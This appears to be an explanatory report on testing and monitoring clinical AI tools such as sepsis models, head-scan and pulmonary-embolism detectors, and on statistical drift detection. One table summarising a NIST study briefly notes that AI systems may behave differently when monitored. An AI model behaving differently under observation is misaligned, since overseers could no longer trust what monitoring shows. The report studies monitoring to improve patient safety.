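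The true number of trials is probably higher. Abulibdeh and colleagues found trials through registration numbers on the FDA's summary pages, so they would have missed any that those pages do not mention. They seem to have missed MASAI, which tested an FDA-cleared product in a single country outside the United States, because their analysis lists no trial of that kind. In *Randomised controlled trials evaluating artificial intelligence in clinical practice*, Han, Acosta and colleagues identified 86 randomised trials of clinical AI, although many of the systems tested may not be FDA-authorised devices. The main result was positive in 81% of the 86 trials, which is high enough to raise the suspicion that some unfavourable trials are never published.

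Other counts also show few trials. *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* found that the FDA's summaries mentioned a randomised trial for six of 691 devices. *FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence Medical Devices in Orthopaedic Surgery* reported that 8.6% of orthopaedic AI devices had a formal clinical trial, 68.6% had only a retrospective analysis and 22.8% had no clinical testing.

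### Whether regulators should require trials

The best argument for requiring trials is that better accuracy does not always help patients. In the colonoscopy trials, the software helped doctors find many more adenomas but few additional advanced growths, which nobody could have learned by scoring the software on stored videos.

Abulibdeh and colleagues add that manufacturers have little reason to run trials voluntarily. Investors reward FDA clearance, and insurers may pay for a cleared device whether or not it improves outcomes. The 510(k) route also lets a gap in the evidence pass from one product to the next, because the older device used for comparison may never have had a rigorous clinical study.

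One proposal would have manufacturers test their devices in three stages. Before clearance, they would test the devices on past data from diverse patients. Around the time of clearance, they would run prospective studies with at least 500 participants in normal clinical work. After clearance, they would run trials at several centres that measure patient-centred outcomes in at least 2,000 participants.

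These sample sizes are hard to defend as general rules. Abulibdeh and colleagues say 500 is not arbitrary because most existing trials are smaller, but that does not show that 500 is enough. The right number depends on how common the outcome is. With the head-scan tool in use, about one scan in 1,000 has a bleed that goes undetected, so a trial of 2,000 patients would contain about two such cases. MASAI enrolled more than 100,000 women, and its results were still consistent with either a fall or a slight rise in interval cancers.

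Another objection is that trials take a long time. The first women entered MASAI in 2021 and the final results appeared in 2026, by which time a newer version of the software existed. Abulibdeh and colleagues acknowledge that a version may be obsolete before its trial ends, and that trials are hard to run across hospitals with different record systems. Strictly requiring trials could also keep useful software from patients for years and favour large companies that can afford the delay.

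Basing the required evidence on what the software changes would meet most of these objections. If a program measures an organ and a radiologist can check the result on the screen, a good accuracy study and a local test may be enough. A trial is much more important when the software removes a human check, as in MASAI, or leads doctors to treat patients they would not otherwise have treated. In those cases, the outcome depends on how people behave and whether the extra treatment helps, which accuracy studies do not measure.

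### The second Epic Sepsis Model

A hospital that buys a well-tested product still has to find out how it performs locally, as the second version of Epic's sepsis model shows. Epic released this version in 2022, after outside researchers had found serious faults in the first. By August 2025, 95 healthcare organisations with 731 hospitals were using it.

*Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* covers 227,091 hospital encounters, 7,401 of them involving sepsis, at four US health systems. Each system had first fine-tuned the model, adjusting its parameters on data from the system's own past patients. For each system, the researchers then found the score at which the model flagged 60% of sepsis cases.

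| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encounters | 32,642 | 36,211 | 54,420 | 103,818 |
| Encounters with sepsis, after exclusions | 4.1% | 6.4% | 3.5% | 1.8% |
| AUROC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Score threshold for 60% sensitivity | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Specificity | 0.83 | 0.88 | 0.94 | 0.96 |
| PPV | 0.13 | 0.26 | 0.25 | 0.20 |
| Sepsis cases excluded for lack of an early blood count | 30.1% | 15.4% | 9.8% | 20.0% |

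The new model did better at every site than the first version, whose AUROC ranged from 0.65 to 0.84 on the same patients. Epic's own figures for the new model, 0.83 to 0.86, were roughly accurate this time, with one site slightly below that range and two above it. The new model also kept most of its accuracy when the researchers counted only scores from before doctors had ordered antibiotics, cultures or a lactate test, with AUROCs of 0.80 to 0.90.

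If Michigan had copied Emory's threshold of 37, its model would have flagged fewer than the 60% of cases it flagged at 14. Staff might have welcomed the change because there would also have been fewer false alarms. If Emory had copied Michigan's threshold of 14, it would have caught more cases but given nurses many more false alarms. The study does not report sensitivity at copied thresholds, so a hospital would need its own data to measure the error. Fine-tuning makes copying even less sensible, because the same score at the two hospitals comes from differently adjusted models.

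Copying another hospital's staffing plan would also be a mistake. At the thresholds in the table, 10,000 encounters would produce about 210 correct flags and 580 false ones at Emory, compared with about 250 correct and 1,600 false at Michigan. A hospital like Michigan that planned for Emory's workload would get nearly three times as many false flags as it expected.

The 60% figure also overstates how many patients with sepsis the model can help. Epic advises hospitals not to use scores from the first hour if the patient has no blood count yet, and the researchers excluded patients who developed sepsis in that time. These patients made up 30.1% of sepsis cases at Michigan. If they are counted as missed, the model flagged about 42% of sepsis cases at Michigan and 54% at Emory. A hospital could narrow this gap by taking blood sooner, without changing the model.

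The researchers suggest that the model detects sepsis more easily when patients already have it on arrival. Emory and MetroHealth had more such cases, while Michigan and Oregon are specialist centres whose patients stay longer and have more complex illnesses. They found no sign that performance differed by age, sex, race or ethnicity beyond what differences in sepsis rates would explain.

The alerts were live, so they may have prompted the orders that define a Sepsis-3 case and made the model look more accurate. Sepsis rates did not change after the launch, which makes a large effect of this kind less likely. The study had no comparison group for patient outcomes, so it can't show whether the new model saves lives.

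### Testing and launch at one hospital

Most hospitals will never run a formal trial of an AI system, but they can test one on their own patients and introduce it in stages. *Does It Work, Help, and Stay?* (2025) recommends that radiology departments validate a tool on the institution's own data, deploy it in a limited trial before full use, and then assess its value and continue to monitor its performance.

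The American College of Radiology (2026) has approved similar recommendations, written with the Society for Imaging Informatics in Medicine (SIIM). The *ACR-SIIM Practice Parameter for Imaging Artificial Intelligence (AI)* recommends that each practice set up a governance group that includes at least one imaging physician. Members should not help decide on products they have requested. The group agrees on measures of acceptable performance before testing starts. In the acceptance test, clinicians evaluate the tool on local images of varying quality from different makes of scanner. They can do this on a separate computer system or by giving the tool to a few users first.

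The recommendations do not create a legal standard of care, and they let each practice choose the pass mark and the number of scans. The college's council may consider a formal accreditation programme in spring 2027, according to AuntMinnie's *SIIM*.

The hospital can begin by checking that its installed copy of the head-scan tool behaves like the version the manufacturer tested. Kadoury and colleagues supply each PACS-AI model with ten benchmark examinations, and the model must reproduce the developers' predictions on them at every hospital before deployment. Ten examinations are too few to measure accuracy, but they can reveal a faulty installation within minutes. The team introduced this check after different versions of PyTorch, a common software library, processed images differently and gave inconsistent results. Their audit of the platform's models also found missing files and a model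 labelled with the wrong type of image.

The hospital can then test the tool on past scans from each of its scanners and choose a threshold. After that, it runs the tool on 2,780 consecutive scans without showing radiologists its results, which takes about seven weeks. Radiologists read the scans in the usual order. A second radiologist settles disagreements between the first reader and the tool, and re-reads a random sample of the scans that neither flagged. The results show whether sensitivity is above the floor of 0.85 and whether false alarms stay below five a day. Staff also record how many scans the tool failed to process and how long each result took, because a flag is useless if it arrives after the radiologist has read the scan.

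Silent running also provides a baseline for how well the radiologists detect bleeds without the tool's influence, because they cannot see its flags. The hospital's limits assume that they catch 80% of the bleeds the tool misses. The tool would miss only about 14 of the 139 bleeds, too few to measure their catch rate precisely, but a very low rate would still be a reason to stop.

A hospital that is replacing an older system cannot always get a baseline unaffected by alerts. The four health systems that tested Epic's new sepsis model relied on sepsis alerts for patient care, so they could not run both versions silently. Such a hospital can keep the old alerts on and run the new model silently, but the old alerts will still affect treatment.

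In the next phase, a few radiologists use the tool in their clinical work, preferably during the day when colleagues can help. The second readings have to continue so that the hospital can tell whether these radiologists become less careful with unflagged scans. User ratings are not enough. In Montreal, clinicians rated 14.9% of the reports the models returned, and 78.1% of the ratings were positive. But clinicians looked more often at flagged cases and at cases where they disagreed with the model, and Kadoury and colleagues warn that such ratings are a biased measure of accuracy.

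If these results also stay within the limits, the hospital can extend the tool to other shifts or sites. It can draw lots for the order in which they start, which takes little effort and turns the launch into a small stepped trial. The trial would be too small to detect a change in deaths, but it could show whether patients with a bleed get treatment sooner.

Before each extension, the governance group records the software version, the threshold, the intended patients and the test results, and names the person who can take the tool offline. In training, new users learn what the tool misses as well as what it finds, and they practise working without it so that they can return to the ordinary queue when it fails.

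## Choosing what to monitor and collecting the data

After launch, a hospital needs a monitoring plan to find out whether the tool still works as well as it did in testing. The plan states what staff will measure, in which patients, how often, and from which data. It also states who is responsible and what happens when a figure crosses a limit. The American College of Radiology (ACR) also advises practices to keep an inventory of every AI tool in use, with its version and intended use.

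This is a possible plan for the imaginary head-scan tool, using the limits that the hospital set before testing:

| Question | Measure | Data | How often | Owner | Response |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is it running on the right scans? | Share of eligible scans with a result, by scanner and scan type | Hospital's scan list, matched to the tool's results | Daily | IT lead | Below 95%: trace the missing scans the same day |
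| Have the inputs changed? | Patients' ages, scanner models, scan settings | Scan records | Weekly | Imaging physicist | Re-read extra scans of the new kind |
| Have the outputs changed? | Share of scans flagged (about 9% expected) | Tool's results | Weekly | Radiology manager | Check the first two rows, then review recent scans |
| Is it still accurate? | Sensitivity over all eligible scans | Radiology reports and expert re-reading | Quarterly | Head of radiology | Below 0.88: investigate. Below 0.85: stop |
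| How do people use it? | Share of the tool's misses that radiologists catch | Expert re-reading | Quarterly | Head of radiology | Below 75%: investigate. Below 70%: stop |
| What happens to patients? | Undetected bleeds, time from scan to treatment | Patient records | Quarterly | Medical director | Above 25 undetected bleeds a year: investigate. Above 30: stop |

The checks at the top take little time and few resources, and they help explain problems that appear further down. If sensitivity falls, for example, staff should first check whether the tool received all the scans.

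How often to measure depends on how fast the data arrive. The hospital does about 55 head scans a day, enough to show by evening that a scanner has stopped sending images. Only about 19 scans a week show a bleed, so a weekly sensitivity figure would vary widely by chance.

Ardic and Dinc warn that a single headline measure can miss a clinically important decline, and they recommend a small set of measures that staff can interpret. Their template assigns duties to both the vendor and the hospital. For each task, it lists who does the work, who is accountable for it, and whom to consult or inform.

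### NIST's study of monitoring

There is no agreed standard for such plans. Rao and colleagues studied current practice for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) by reviewing 87 papers and holding three workshops in April and May 2025. In their results, published in March 2026, they report more than 250 participants, although their workshop attendance figures add up to 216. Two reviewers sorted the participants' comments and excerpts from the papers into six categories of monitoring.

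| Category | What it covers | Main gaps and barriers |
|---|---|---|
| Functionality | Whether the system still works as intended | Few verified answers to score against, no agreed baselines, drift that is hard to detect |
| Operational | Whether the service runs consistently | Logs scattered across many computers |
| Human factors | How people and the system interact | Little knowledge of users' behaviour, costly feedback |
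| Security | Attacks and misuse | Systems that may behave differently when monitored |
| Compliance | Laws, standards and terms of use | Complicated and changing rules |
| Large-scale impacts | Wider effects on people | No settled measures of benefit, incident logs that miss widely spread harm |

Some barriers affected every category. Participants and papers described a lack of trusted standards, poor sharing of information between developers and users, rapid changes in the technology, weak incentives, and a shortage of money and qualified staff. Monitoring can also threaten the privacy of the people whose data it uses. One participant said it was unclear what to do once monitoring had detected an anomaly.

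Participants also mentioned the "streetlight effect", the habit of searching where data are easy to get. A hospital can log a tool's response time automatically, but it needs an expert to find the bleeds the tool missed. A monitoring plan built around the available data might therefore measure speed carefully and leave out missed bleeds, the main harm.

Human factors came up more in the workshops than in the papers, and security came up more in the papers. Operational monitoring and compliance got less attention in both. These counts depend on who attended and which papers the team chose, and the study focuses on generative AI, so they don't show which kind of monitoring matters most in a hospital. At a hospital in Dublin, an operational failure affected more than a fifth of the scans its tool should have read.

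### The scans that the tool never analysed

A pulmonary embolism is a clot that blocks an artery in the lungs. Scans ordered for other reasons sometimes show one, but radiologists can easily overlook it because they are looking for something else. In February 2023, the Mater Misericordiae University Hospital in Dublin introduced a tool from Aidoc that checks such scans for clots and alerts a trainee radiologist. *Incidental pulmonary embolism detection on routine contrast-enhanced computed tomography* (O'Herlihy, Gorman and colleagues, 2026) compares the last four months of 2022, before the hospital had the tool, with the same months of 2023.

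Radiologists reported incidental clots on 0.35% of eligible scans in the first period (17 of 4,888) and 0.63% in the second (35 of 5,523). But the tool did not analyse 1,179 of the eligible scans in the second period.

| Measure, late 2023 | Count | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity on analysed scans | 21 of 32 clots | 65.6% |
| Sensitivity over all eligible scans | 21 of 35 clots | 60.0% |
| PPV, by either method | 21 of 27 flags | 77.8% |
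| Eligible scans analysed | 4,344 of 5,523 | 78.7% |
| Heart-artery scans analysed | 121 of 322 | 37.6% |
| Scans of the aortic arch and neck arteries analysed | 212 of 605 | 35.0% |

Most of the usual measures do not show this failure. PPV stays the same because a tool cannot raise a false alarm on a scan it never receives. Overall accuracy is 99.6% whether or not the missing scans are counted, and a tool that flagged nothing would have scored 99.4%. Sensitivity on analysed scans does not show the failure either, because its denominator includes only clots in scans the tool received. If the hospital had sent the tool half as many scans, sensitivity could still have been 65.6%.

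O'Herlihy and colleagues therefore also counted every eligible scan without a result as unflagged. This lowered sensitivity to 60%, because three of the 35 clots were on scans the tool had not analysed. Even this figure is weak evidence of a problem, since with 35 clots the 95% confidence interval runs from about 44% to 74%.

Tracking the share of scans analysed would have revealed the problem much sooner. The hospital averaged about 53 heart-artery and neck-artery scans a week, but the tool returned results for only about 19. Anyone counting results by scan type could have seen the gap within a week. Instead, the fault lasted until near the end of the four months, when the hospital contacted the vendor and corrected how its system selected images and sent them to the tool.

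Those two scan types account for about half of the missing analyses. The tool also failed to analyse 585 of the other 4,596 scans, or about one in eight, and the researchers could not later determine why. A hospital should therefore record the reason for each missing result when it occurs.

The denominator for coverage has to come from the hospital's own list of scans. The tool's log may contain only the scans that reached it, so it could show complete coverage while hundreds are missing. Staff also need to define an eligible scan from the tool's intended use before they look at the results. If they define it as one that the tool accepts, the scans it doesn't accept won't be counted as missing.

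Reporting both sensitivities is useful because they point to different remedies. Low sensitivity on analysed scans suggests a problem with the software or the images. If that sensitivity is steady but overall sensitivity falls, the hospital should check how scans reach the tool.

### Changes in inputs and outputs

Staff can check inputs without waiting for a diagnosis. In Dublin, the number of heart-artery scans rose from 98 in the first period to 322 in the second, or from 2% to nearly 6% of eligible scans. The tool failed to analyse most scans of this type, so as they became more common, the average share of scans analysed would have fallen even if the fault had not worsened.

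Scan settings also need checking. Radiology Business' *ACR expands programs to help radiology practices integrate and trust AI* mentions that an individual radiologist may find it hard to notice a change in CT slice thickness. Such a change does not prove the tool has become less accurate, so a reasonable first response is to have an expert re-read some of the new scans, and to restrict the tool if the re-reading shows a problem.

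Outputs are just as easy to collect but harder to interpret. A fall in the share of scans flagged could mean that fewer patients are ill, that images have changed or that the software is faulty. The measure is also more useful when flags are common. The Dublin tool raised 27 flags in four months, fewer than two a week, so a week without one means little. The head-scan tool should raise about 36 a week, so a week with ten would call for an immediate check. For less obvious changes, the hospital needs a statistical test.

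### Where the labels come from

To measure accuracy, staff need labels, which are verified answers to compare with the tool's results. They can take these from radiology reports, later diagnoses or expert review.

Radiology reports are the easiest source of labels to obtain because radiologists already write them. The Dublin researchers searched the reports for words such as "embolism" and "filling defect", then read the matching reports. But the radiologists could see the tool's flags, so the labels were not independent of the tool. If a radiologist wrongly accepted a flag, the error would count as a correct detection, and a clot that both the tool and the radiologist overlooked would not count as a miss.

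This second error could be large. O'Herlihy and colleagues cite a study of patients with cancer in which the original reports omitted 72% of the incidental clots that researchers later found with the help of AI. If the Dublin tool and radiologists had both missed another 15 clots, the tool's sensitivity across all scans would be 21 of 50, or 42%.

Later diagnoses can reveal some of these misses, for example when a patient returns with symptoms, but they come late, and the hospital may never learn about a patient who went elsewhere. A clot found two months later may also be new rather than missed. A small clot that was missed may dissolve before anyone diagnoses it, so the miss is never discovered. Treatment can also remove evidence that a flag was correct, because a patient who receives blood thinners may never develop symptoms.

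For systems that predict a future event, the natural label is whether the event later happens. Ardic and Dinc suggest comparing the number of events observed with the number expected from the predicted risks. If the predicted risks add up to 20 deaths and 30 patients die, the ratio of observed to expected deaths is 1.5, and the system is underestimating risk. Effective treatment distorts this measure too.

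Expert review is usually the best way to find errors that both the tool and the first reader made. It is expensive, and experts can disagree or overlook the same faint clot. They may also look harder if they know the tool flagged a scan. The hospital can reduce these problems by hiding the earlier results and having a second expert settle doubtful cases. A practical compromise is to use reports for every scan and have experts review a sample to check how reliable the reports are.

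### Random and targeted samples

The Dublin figures show how much work such a sample takes. Re-reading the 27 flagged scans is quick and is enough to calculate PPV, but not sensitivity, because every missed clot is on an unflagged scan. The 5,496 unflagged scans contained 14 known clots, or one in about 390, so an expert would have to re-read about 3,900 randomly chosen scans to find ten. At five minutes a scan, this would take eight weeks of full-time work.

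Targeted sampling finds more errors for the same effort. The Dublin researchers re-examined the scans where the tool and the report disagreed. They traced three of the six false alarms to the way blood and contrast dye had mixed, two to streaks in the image and one to enlarged lymph nodes. Such a review can help a vendor improve the software, but it cannot be used to measure how often the tool misses clots, because it leaves out the scans where the tool and the radiologist made the same mistake.

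A hospital can combine the two methods by sampling some groups more heavily than others. In late 2023, radiologists reported clots on 22 of 1,600 scans of inpatients and 13 of 3,923 scans of other patients. The hospital could re-read a random half of the inpatient scans and a random tenth of the rest, about 1,190 in all. On average, this sample would include about 12 of the reported clots, compared with seven or eight in a purely random sample of the same size.

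To estimate the total, staff would count each missed clot in an inpatient as two and each one in any other patient as ten. This corrects for the uneven sampling if they chose scans at random within each group and recorded the proportions. The drawback is that a single miss among the other patients adds ten to the estimate. If these patients matter most to the hospital, it should sample more of them.

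### How people use the tool and what happens to patients

Requiring a clinician to check every result does not show that the checks work. *ECRI says it will work with the FDA* (Health Data Management, 2026) reports a warning about this from Schabacker, head of the US healthcare safety nonprofit ECRI. If clinicians only glance at an X-ray, the hospital cannot tell how often they catch serious errors. Schabacker says the hospital should decide what the reviewer has to check and how to audit that check.

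Everyday records can help with the audit. In Dublin, the trainee who receives an alert marks it as true, false or indeterminate, so the hospital can see whether someone assessed each alert and what they decided. Radiologists also reported 14 clots that the tool had not flagged, so they were still looking for clots themselves. It is unclear from the study which clots radiologists reported because of a flag and which they reported because the new tool had made them more watchful.

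The tool also seems to have created more work. Radiologists recommended a second, dedicated scan for five of 17 patients with an incidental clot in the first period (29%) and 20 of 35 in the second (57%), a rise that was not statistically significant. But recommendations per 1,000 eligible scans more than tripled, from about 1.0 to 3.6. The rate per eligible scan is the better measure of workload because it also includes the extra scans that result from reporting more clots. Each extra scan exposes a patient to more radiation and contrast dye.

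The benefit to patients is less clear. Across the two periods, 40 of the 52 clots led to an immediate change in treatment, usually starting or increasing blood thinners. Most of the additional clots were in smaller arteries, and O'Herlihy and colleagues say it is uncertain whether such clots need treatment. In a study of unreported clots in patients with cancer, most shrank or disappeared without treatment, but in almost a quarter of the patients a clot grew or a new one formed.

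A monitoring plan for this tool should therefore include serious bleeding among patients who receive blood thinners, as well as later clots, because treatment alone is not evidence that patients benefited. Earlier research rarely shows whether patients benefit, because hardly any AI devices have the patient-outcome studies that Abulibdeh and colleagues looked for. One hospital's records can reveal a serious problem, but without a comparison group they rarely show whether the tool caused it.

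### The Assess-AI registry

The ACR introduced Assess-AI, a national registry for monitoring radiology AI, in late 2024. According to ACR's *Assess-AI FAQs*, hospitals submit details of each scan, the AI result, the patient's demographics and the text of the radiology report. Software at the hospital helps staff remove identifying information before they send the data, though the date of the scan remains.

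A large language model extracts findings from each report, such as whether the radiologist found bleeding inside the skull. The registry then calculates how often the AI result and the report agree. It compares each hospital with a national benchmark and with hospitals of a similar type, region, trauma level and urban or rural setting. Hospitals still have the images, so they can examine the disagreements locally. The registry covers 12 uses, including detecting brain bleeds, pulmonary embolism and neck fractures. ACR's *Assess AI Report User Guide* adds that a national dashboard, updated monthly, combines anonymised data from all sites and vendors.

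The ACR calls the extracted answers "surrogate ground truth" because no radiologist has checked them. They have all the biases of radiology reports, and the language model can add its own errors. For rare conditions, even a low error rate can distort the results. Suppose the language model wrongly found a clot in 0.5% of the 5,488 Dublin reports that did not mention one. These errors would add 27 false cases to the 35 real ones, and the tool's apparent sensitivity would fall from 60% to about 34%.

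When a condition is rare, overall agreement is as misleading as overall accuracy, so a hospital should look at agreement separately for scans with and without the condition. It should also check that its submission includes eligible scans with no AI result, because a fault like the one in Dublin would not appear in the data without them.

Participation seems to have started slowly. Radiology Business reported early on that four health systems were fully connected and dozens more were in the process of joining. A benchmark from so few systems is a poor guide to US hospitals in general, especially if those that join are unusually careful about AI. Fees range from $1,500 to $12,500 depending on the number of sites and radiologists, plus $500 for hospitals new to the ACR's registries.

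Accreditation may soon give hospitals another reason to take part in organised monitoring. On December 1, 2026, the American College of Radiology (ACR) launched an accreditation programme for radiology facilities that use AI (Imaging Technology News, *ACR Creates Radiology Facility AI Accreditation Program*, 2026). It will assess how facilities govern, deploy and monitor AI, starting with ten pilot sites in 2027 (Jeffries, *ACR launches world’s 1st AI accreditation program for radiology facilities*, 2026).

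### The FDA's contract with ECRI

Schabacker announced on November 18, 2026 that the FDA had given ECRI a contract to help develop a way to evaluate AI devices in real-world use. Health Data Management reports that ECRI was looking for US hospitals to help build it, but that Schabacker did not give the contract's value, a timetable or the names of any hospitals. ECRI (2026) confirmed the contract in a press release on December 3. The work is separate from ECRI's network for reporting problems with individual devices.

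*FDA Contracts Post-Market AI Monitoring Infrastructure* (Yesil, 2026) reports that the FDA's device centre awarded the contract and that ECRI will recruit an advisory group of hospitals until March 2027. ECRI will analyse 12 months of data from devices in use, then publish interactive dashboards and evaluation reports. Yesil describes a nationwide system that will monitor performance in real time, which goes further than Schabacker's account of a framework still under development. The project itself does not require hospitals or manufacturers to monitor devices. If recruitment continues until March and the analysis needs a full year of new data, complete results are unlikely before 2028.

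### What pooled data can reveal

Data from other hospitals is most useful for checking whether a hospital's own baseline is normal. When the Dublin hospital first set up its tool, most heart-artery scans were not reaching it, so a comparison with earlier months might have shown no deterioration. If other hospitals' tools had analysed 90% of such scans, Dublin's 38% would have stood out at once.

Pooling data across hospitals also helps find the cause of a change. If sensitivity falls everywhere after a software release, the vendor should investigate the new version. If it falls only in hospitals with one make of scanner, the images are a more likely cause. A hospital that updated its software and replaced its scanner in the same month could not separate the two effects using only its own data.

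Estimates of sensitivity become more precise with more clots. At its late-2023 rate, the Dublin hospital would report about 105 incidental clots a year, enough to measure a sensitivity of 60% to within about nine percentage points. Twenty hospitals of that size could together measure their average sensitivity to within about two points. They could also study smaller groups, such as the scans timed to show the veins, on which the Dublin tool found nine of 16 clots.

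Hospitals that pool their data still have to use the same definitions and report results for each site. If the labels come only from radiology reports, the pooled data cannot reveal a weakness that every site shares. To find clots that both the tool and radiologists routinely overlook, at least some of the hospitals have to pay experts to re-read unflagged scans.

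## Detecting deterioration statistically

The head-scan tool's measured sensitivity will vary from month to month even if nothing has changed. In a month with 83 bleeds, a tool with a true sensitivity of 0.90 has about a one in three chance of scoring below the warning level of 0.88, and about a one in 15 chance of scoring below the stop level of 0.85. Staff who investigated every dip would soon stop taking alarms seriously, but if they waited until a fall was obvious, patients would be harmed in the meantime. Statistical tests let a hospital decide how many false alarms it will tolerate and work out how long a real fall could go unnoticed.

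### Data changes and performance changes

Dolin and colleagues separate two questions that people often confuse. For each, the hospital keeps a null hypothesis unless the data contradict it.

| Question | Null hypothesis | Alternative |
|---|---|---|
| Has the distribution of the data changed? | P₀ = P₁ | P₀ ≠ P₁ |
| Has performance fallen by more than a tolerated margin? | M₀ − M₁ ≤ τ | M₀ − M₁ > τ |

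P is the distribution of the data, M is a performance measure such as sensitivity, and τ is the largest fall in M that the hospital will accept. The subscripts 0 and 1 stand for the baseline and the current period. If M₀ is 0.90 and the lowest acceptable value is 0.85, τ is 0.05. The hospital can also leave out the baseline and test whether M₁ is at least 0.85.

A change in inputs does not always harm performance. If the hospital opens a sports injury clinic, the average patient will be younger, but the tool may find bleeds in young patients just as well. Performance can also fall without any change in inputs, and no test of the inputs can detect this. For example, if a hospital closes its follow-up service for discharged patients, more of them may return even though their ages, diagnoses and test results stay the same. A readmission model would then underestimate their risk.

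Dolin and colleagues propose looking for a change in the data first and testing performance if there is one. Their first stage includes a test for concept drift, which requires verified outcomes. A hospital that tested only the inputs at that stage would not check the readmission model's performance unless the inputs changed, so it should test performance on a fixed schedule.

The choice of performance measure also matters, because a test of AUROC can miss poor calibration, as it did with the veterans' risk scores. *Keeping Medical AI Healthy* (Guan, Bates and Zhou, 2025) describes the same problem in seven models of acute kidney injury, whose calibration worsened over nine years.

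Dolin and colleagues suggest marking each prediction as right or wrong and testing whether the joint distribution of patient characteristics and correctness has changed. This could reveal failures that don't show up in an average, such as errors moving to one group of patients while the total number stays the same. But the test would also respond to a harmless change in the mix of patients, so staff would still have to find out what had changed.

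### Choosing a test for the inputs

The right test depends on what the hospital wants to compare.

| Comparison | Suitable test | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Average of one measurement, such as age | Welch's t-test | Misses changes that leave the average the same |
| Typical value when a few extreme ones distort the average | Mann–Whitney test | Can miss a change in spread |
| Whole distribution of one measurement | Kolmogorov–Smirnov (KS) test | Less sensitive to changes among rare, extreme values |
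| Many measurements together, or images | Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) | Depends on how the analyst defines similarity |

To compare ages with the KS test, an analyst calculates the share of patients at or below each age in both periods and finds the largest gap. With 1,000 patients in the baseline and 385 this week, the gap must exceed 1.36 × √((1,000 + 385) / (1,000 × 385)), or about 0.08, to count as a change at the 5% error level. If 40% of baseline patients were 60 or younger and 50% of this week's are, the largest gap is at least 0.10, and the hospital can conclude that the age distribution has changed.

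With 20,000 patients in each period, a gap of only 0.014 would be statistically significant. Such a small change rarely matters to patients, so a hospital with a lot of data should also decide how large a gap is worth investigating.

Testing each measurement separately can miss a change in how they combine. For example, the shares of elderly patients and of patients who have had a fall could both stay the same while falls became concentrated among the elderly. MMD can detect this. The analyst chooses a function, called a kernel, that gives a high score to two similar patients and a low score to two different ones, then calculates:

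MMD² = average similarity within the baseline + average similarity within the new period − 2 × average similarity between the periods

If nothing has changed, patients from different periods are about as similar to each other as patients from the same period, and the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) is close to zero. To find out how large a value chance could produce, the analyst pools all the patients, randomly divides them into two groups of the original sizes and recalculates MMD, repeating this process perhaps 1,000 times. If fewer than 5% of these shuffles give a value as large as the real one, the change is statistically significant. For images, the analyst can first use a neural network to turn each scan into a list of numbers.

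A more general test can be less sensitive. In *When Drift Detectors Cry Wolf*, Singh (2026) simulated 30 days of monitoring on a dataset about adults' incomes and shifted only their ages. The KS test detected the change on up to 90% of days, while MMD, the more general test, almost never did with default settings. The comparison favours the KS test because only one measurement changed, and it covers only one dataset. Singh also tried the population stability index, a popular measure from credit scoring. With 50 records a day it gave a false alarm on all 30 days, but with 200 it averaged fewer than two false alarms over the 30 days.

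### How many labelled cases a performance test needs

Suppose the hospital wants to detect a fall in the head-scan tool's sensitivity from 0.90 to 0.80. It accepts a 5% chance of a false alarm if sensitivity is still 0.90, and it wants an 80% chance of detecting the fall if it has happened. The second figure is the test's power. A standard approximation gives the number of bleeds with verified answers:

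n = ((1.645 × √(p₀(1 − p₀)) + 0.842 × √(p₁(1 − p₁))) / (p₀ − p₁))²

Here p₀ is 0.90 and p₁ is 0.80, so n is about 69. The hospital sees 1,000 bleeds a year, but how long it has to wait depends on how many scans its experts label.

| Sensitivity under the null hypothesis | True sensitivity | Labelled bleeds | Time if experts label every scan | Time if they label one in ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0.80 | 69 | 25 days | over 8 months |
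| 0.90 | 0.85 | 253 | 3 months | 2.5 years |
| 0.85 | 0.80 | 342 | 4 months | 3.4 years |

Collecting 69 labelled bleeds from one scan in ten takes eight months. In that time, a tool with a sensitivity of 0.80 would miss about 69 more bleeds than at 0.90. If radiologists catch 80% of the tool's misses, about 14 of these additional bleeds would go undetected.

In the last row, which includes the tolerated margin, the hospital needs almost five times as many labels to show that sensitivity has fallen below the floor of 0.85 as to show that it has fallen below 0.90. The calculation treats the baseline as exact. If the hospital had to estimate the baseline from a sample of the same size, it would need 157 bleeds in each period to detect the fall from 0.90 to 0.80.

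The hospital would raise the alarm if the tool missed 12 or more of the 69 bleeds. Because misses come in whole numbers, the chance of a false alarm is 4% and the power is 75%, slightly below the target.

A hospital should not treat the absence of an alarm as proof that the tool is safe, although Dolin and colleagues consider tests of this kind useful for demonstrating sustained performance. The null hypothesis in these tests is that performance is acceptable, and a test with very few labels would nearly always fail to reject it. To demonstrate that the tool is still good enough, the hospital has to start from the assumption that it is not and look for evidence against that, as the MASAI researchers did when they required their data to rule out a 20% rise in interval cancers. Among 69 bleeds, 16 or more misses would be good evidence that sensitivity is below 0.85, five or fewer would be good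 evidence that it is above 0.85, and six to 15 would be inconclusive.

### The cumulative sum chart

A hospital that tests in batches has to wait for each batch to fill, then ignores it when the next one begins. A cumulative sum (CUSUM) chart uses every case as it arrives and adds up small signs of trouble. Hospitals already use such charts to monitor surgeons. For the head-scan tool, the steps are:

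1. Start at zero.
2. After each verified bleed, add 0.693 if the tool missed it or subtract 0.118 if the tool found it.
3. If the total falls below zero, set it back to zero.
4. If the total reaches the alarm level, investigate.

The two scores come from a formula in *Risk-adjusted observed minus expected cumulative sum (RA O-E CUSUM) chart*. A miss is twice as likely at a sensitivity of 0.80 as at 0.90, so it scores the natural logarithm of 2, which is 0.693. A hit is slightly less likely (0.80 against 0.90), so it scores the natural logarithm of 0.80/0.90, which is −0.118. About six hits therefore cancel out one miss.

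This is the chart for an unusually bad run of ten bleeds, with the alarm level at 2.9:

| Bleed | Result | Change | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Hit | −0.118 | 0 |
| 2 | Hit | −0.118 | 0 |
| 3 | Miss | +0.693 | 0.69 |
| 4 | Hit | −0.118 | 0.58 |
| 5 | Miss | +0.693 | 1.27 |
| 6 | Miss | +0.693 | 1.96 |
| 7 | Hit | −0.118 | 1.84 |
| 8 | Hit | −0.118 | 1.73 |
| 9 | Miss | +0.693 | 2.42 |
| 10 | Miss | +0.693 | 3.11: alarm |

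Resetting the total to zero prevents earlier hits from offsetting later misses. Without the reset, 100 hits in a row would lower the total to −11.8, and it would take 17 consecutive misses to bring it back to about zero.

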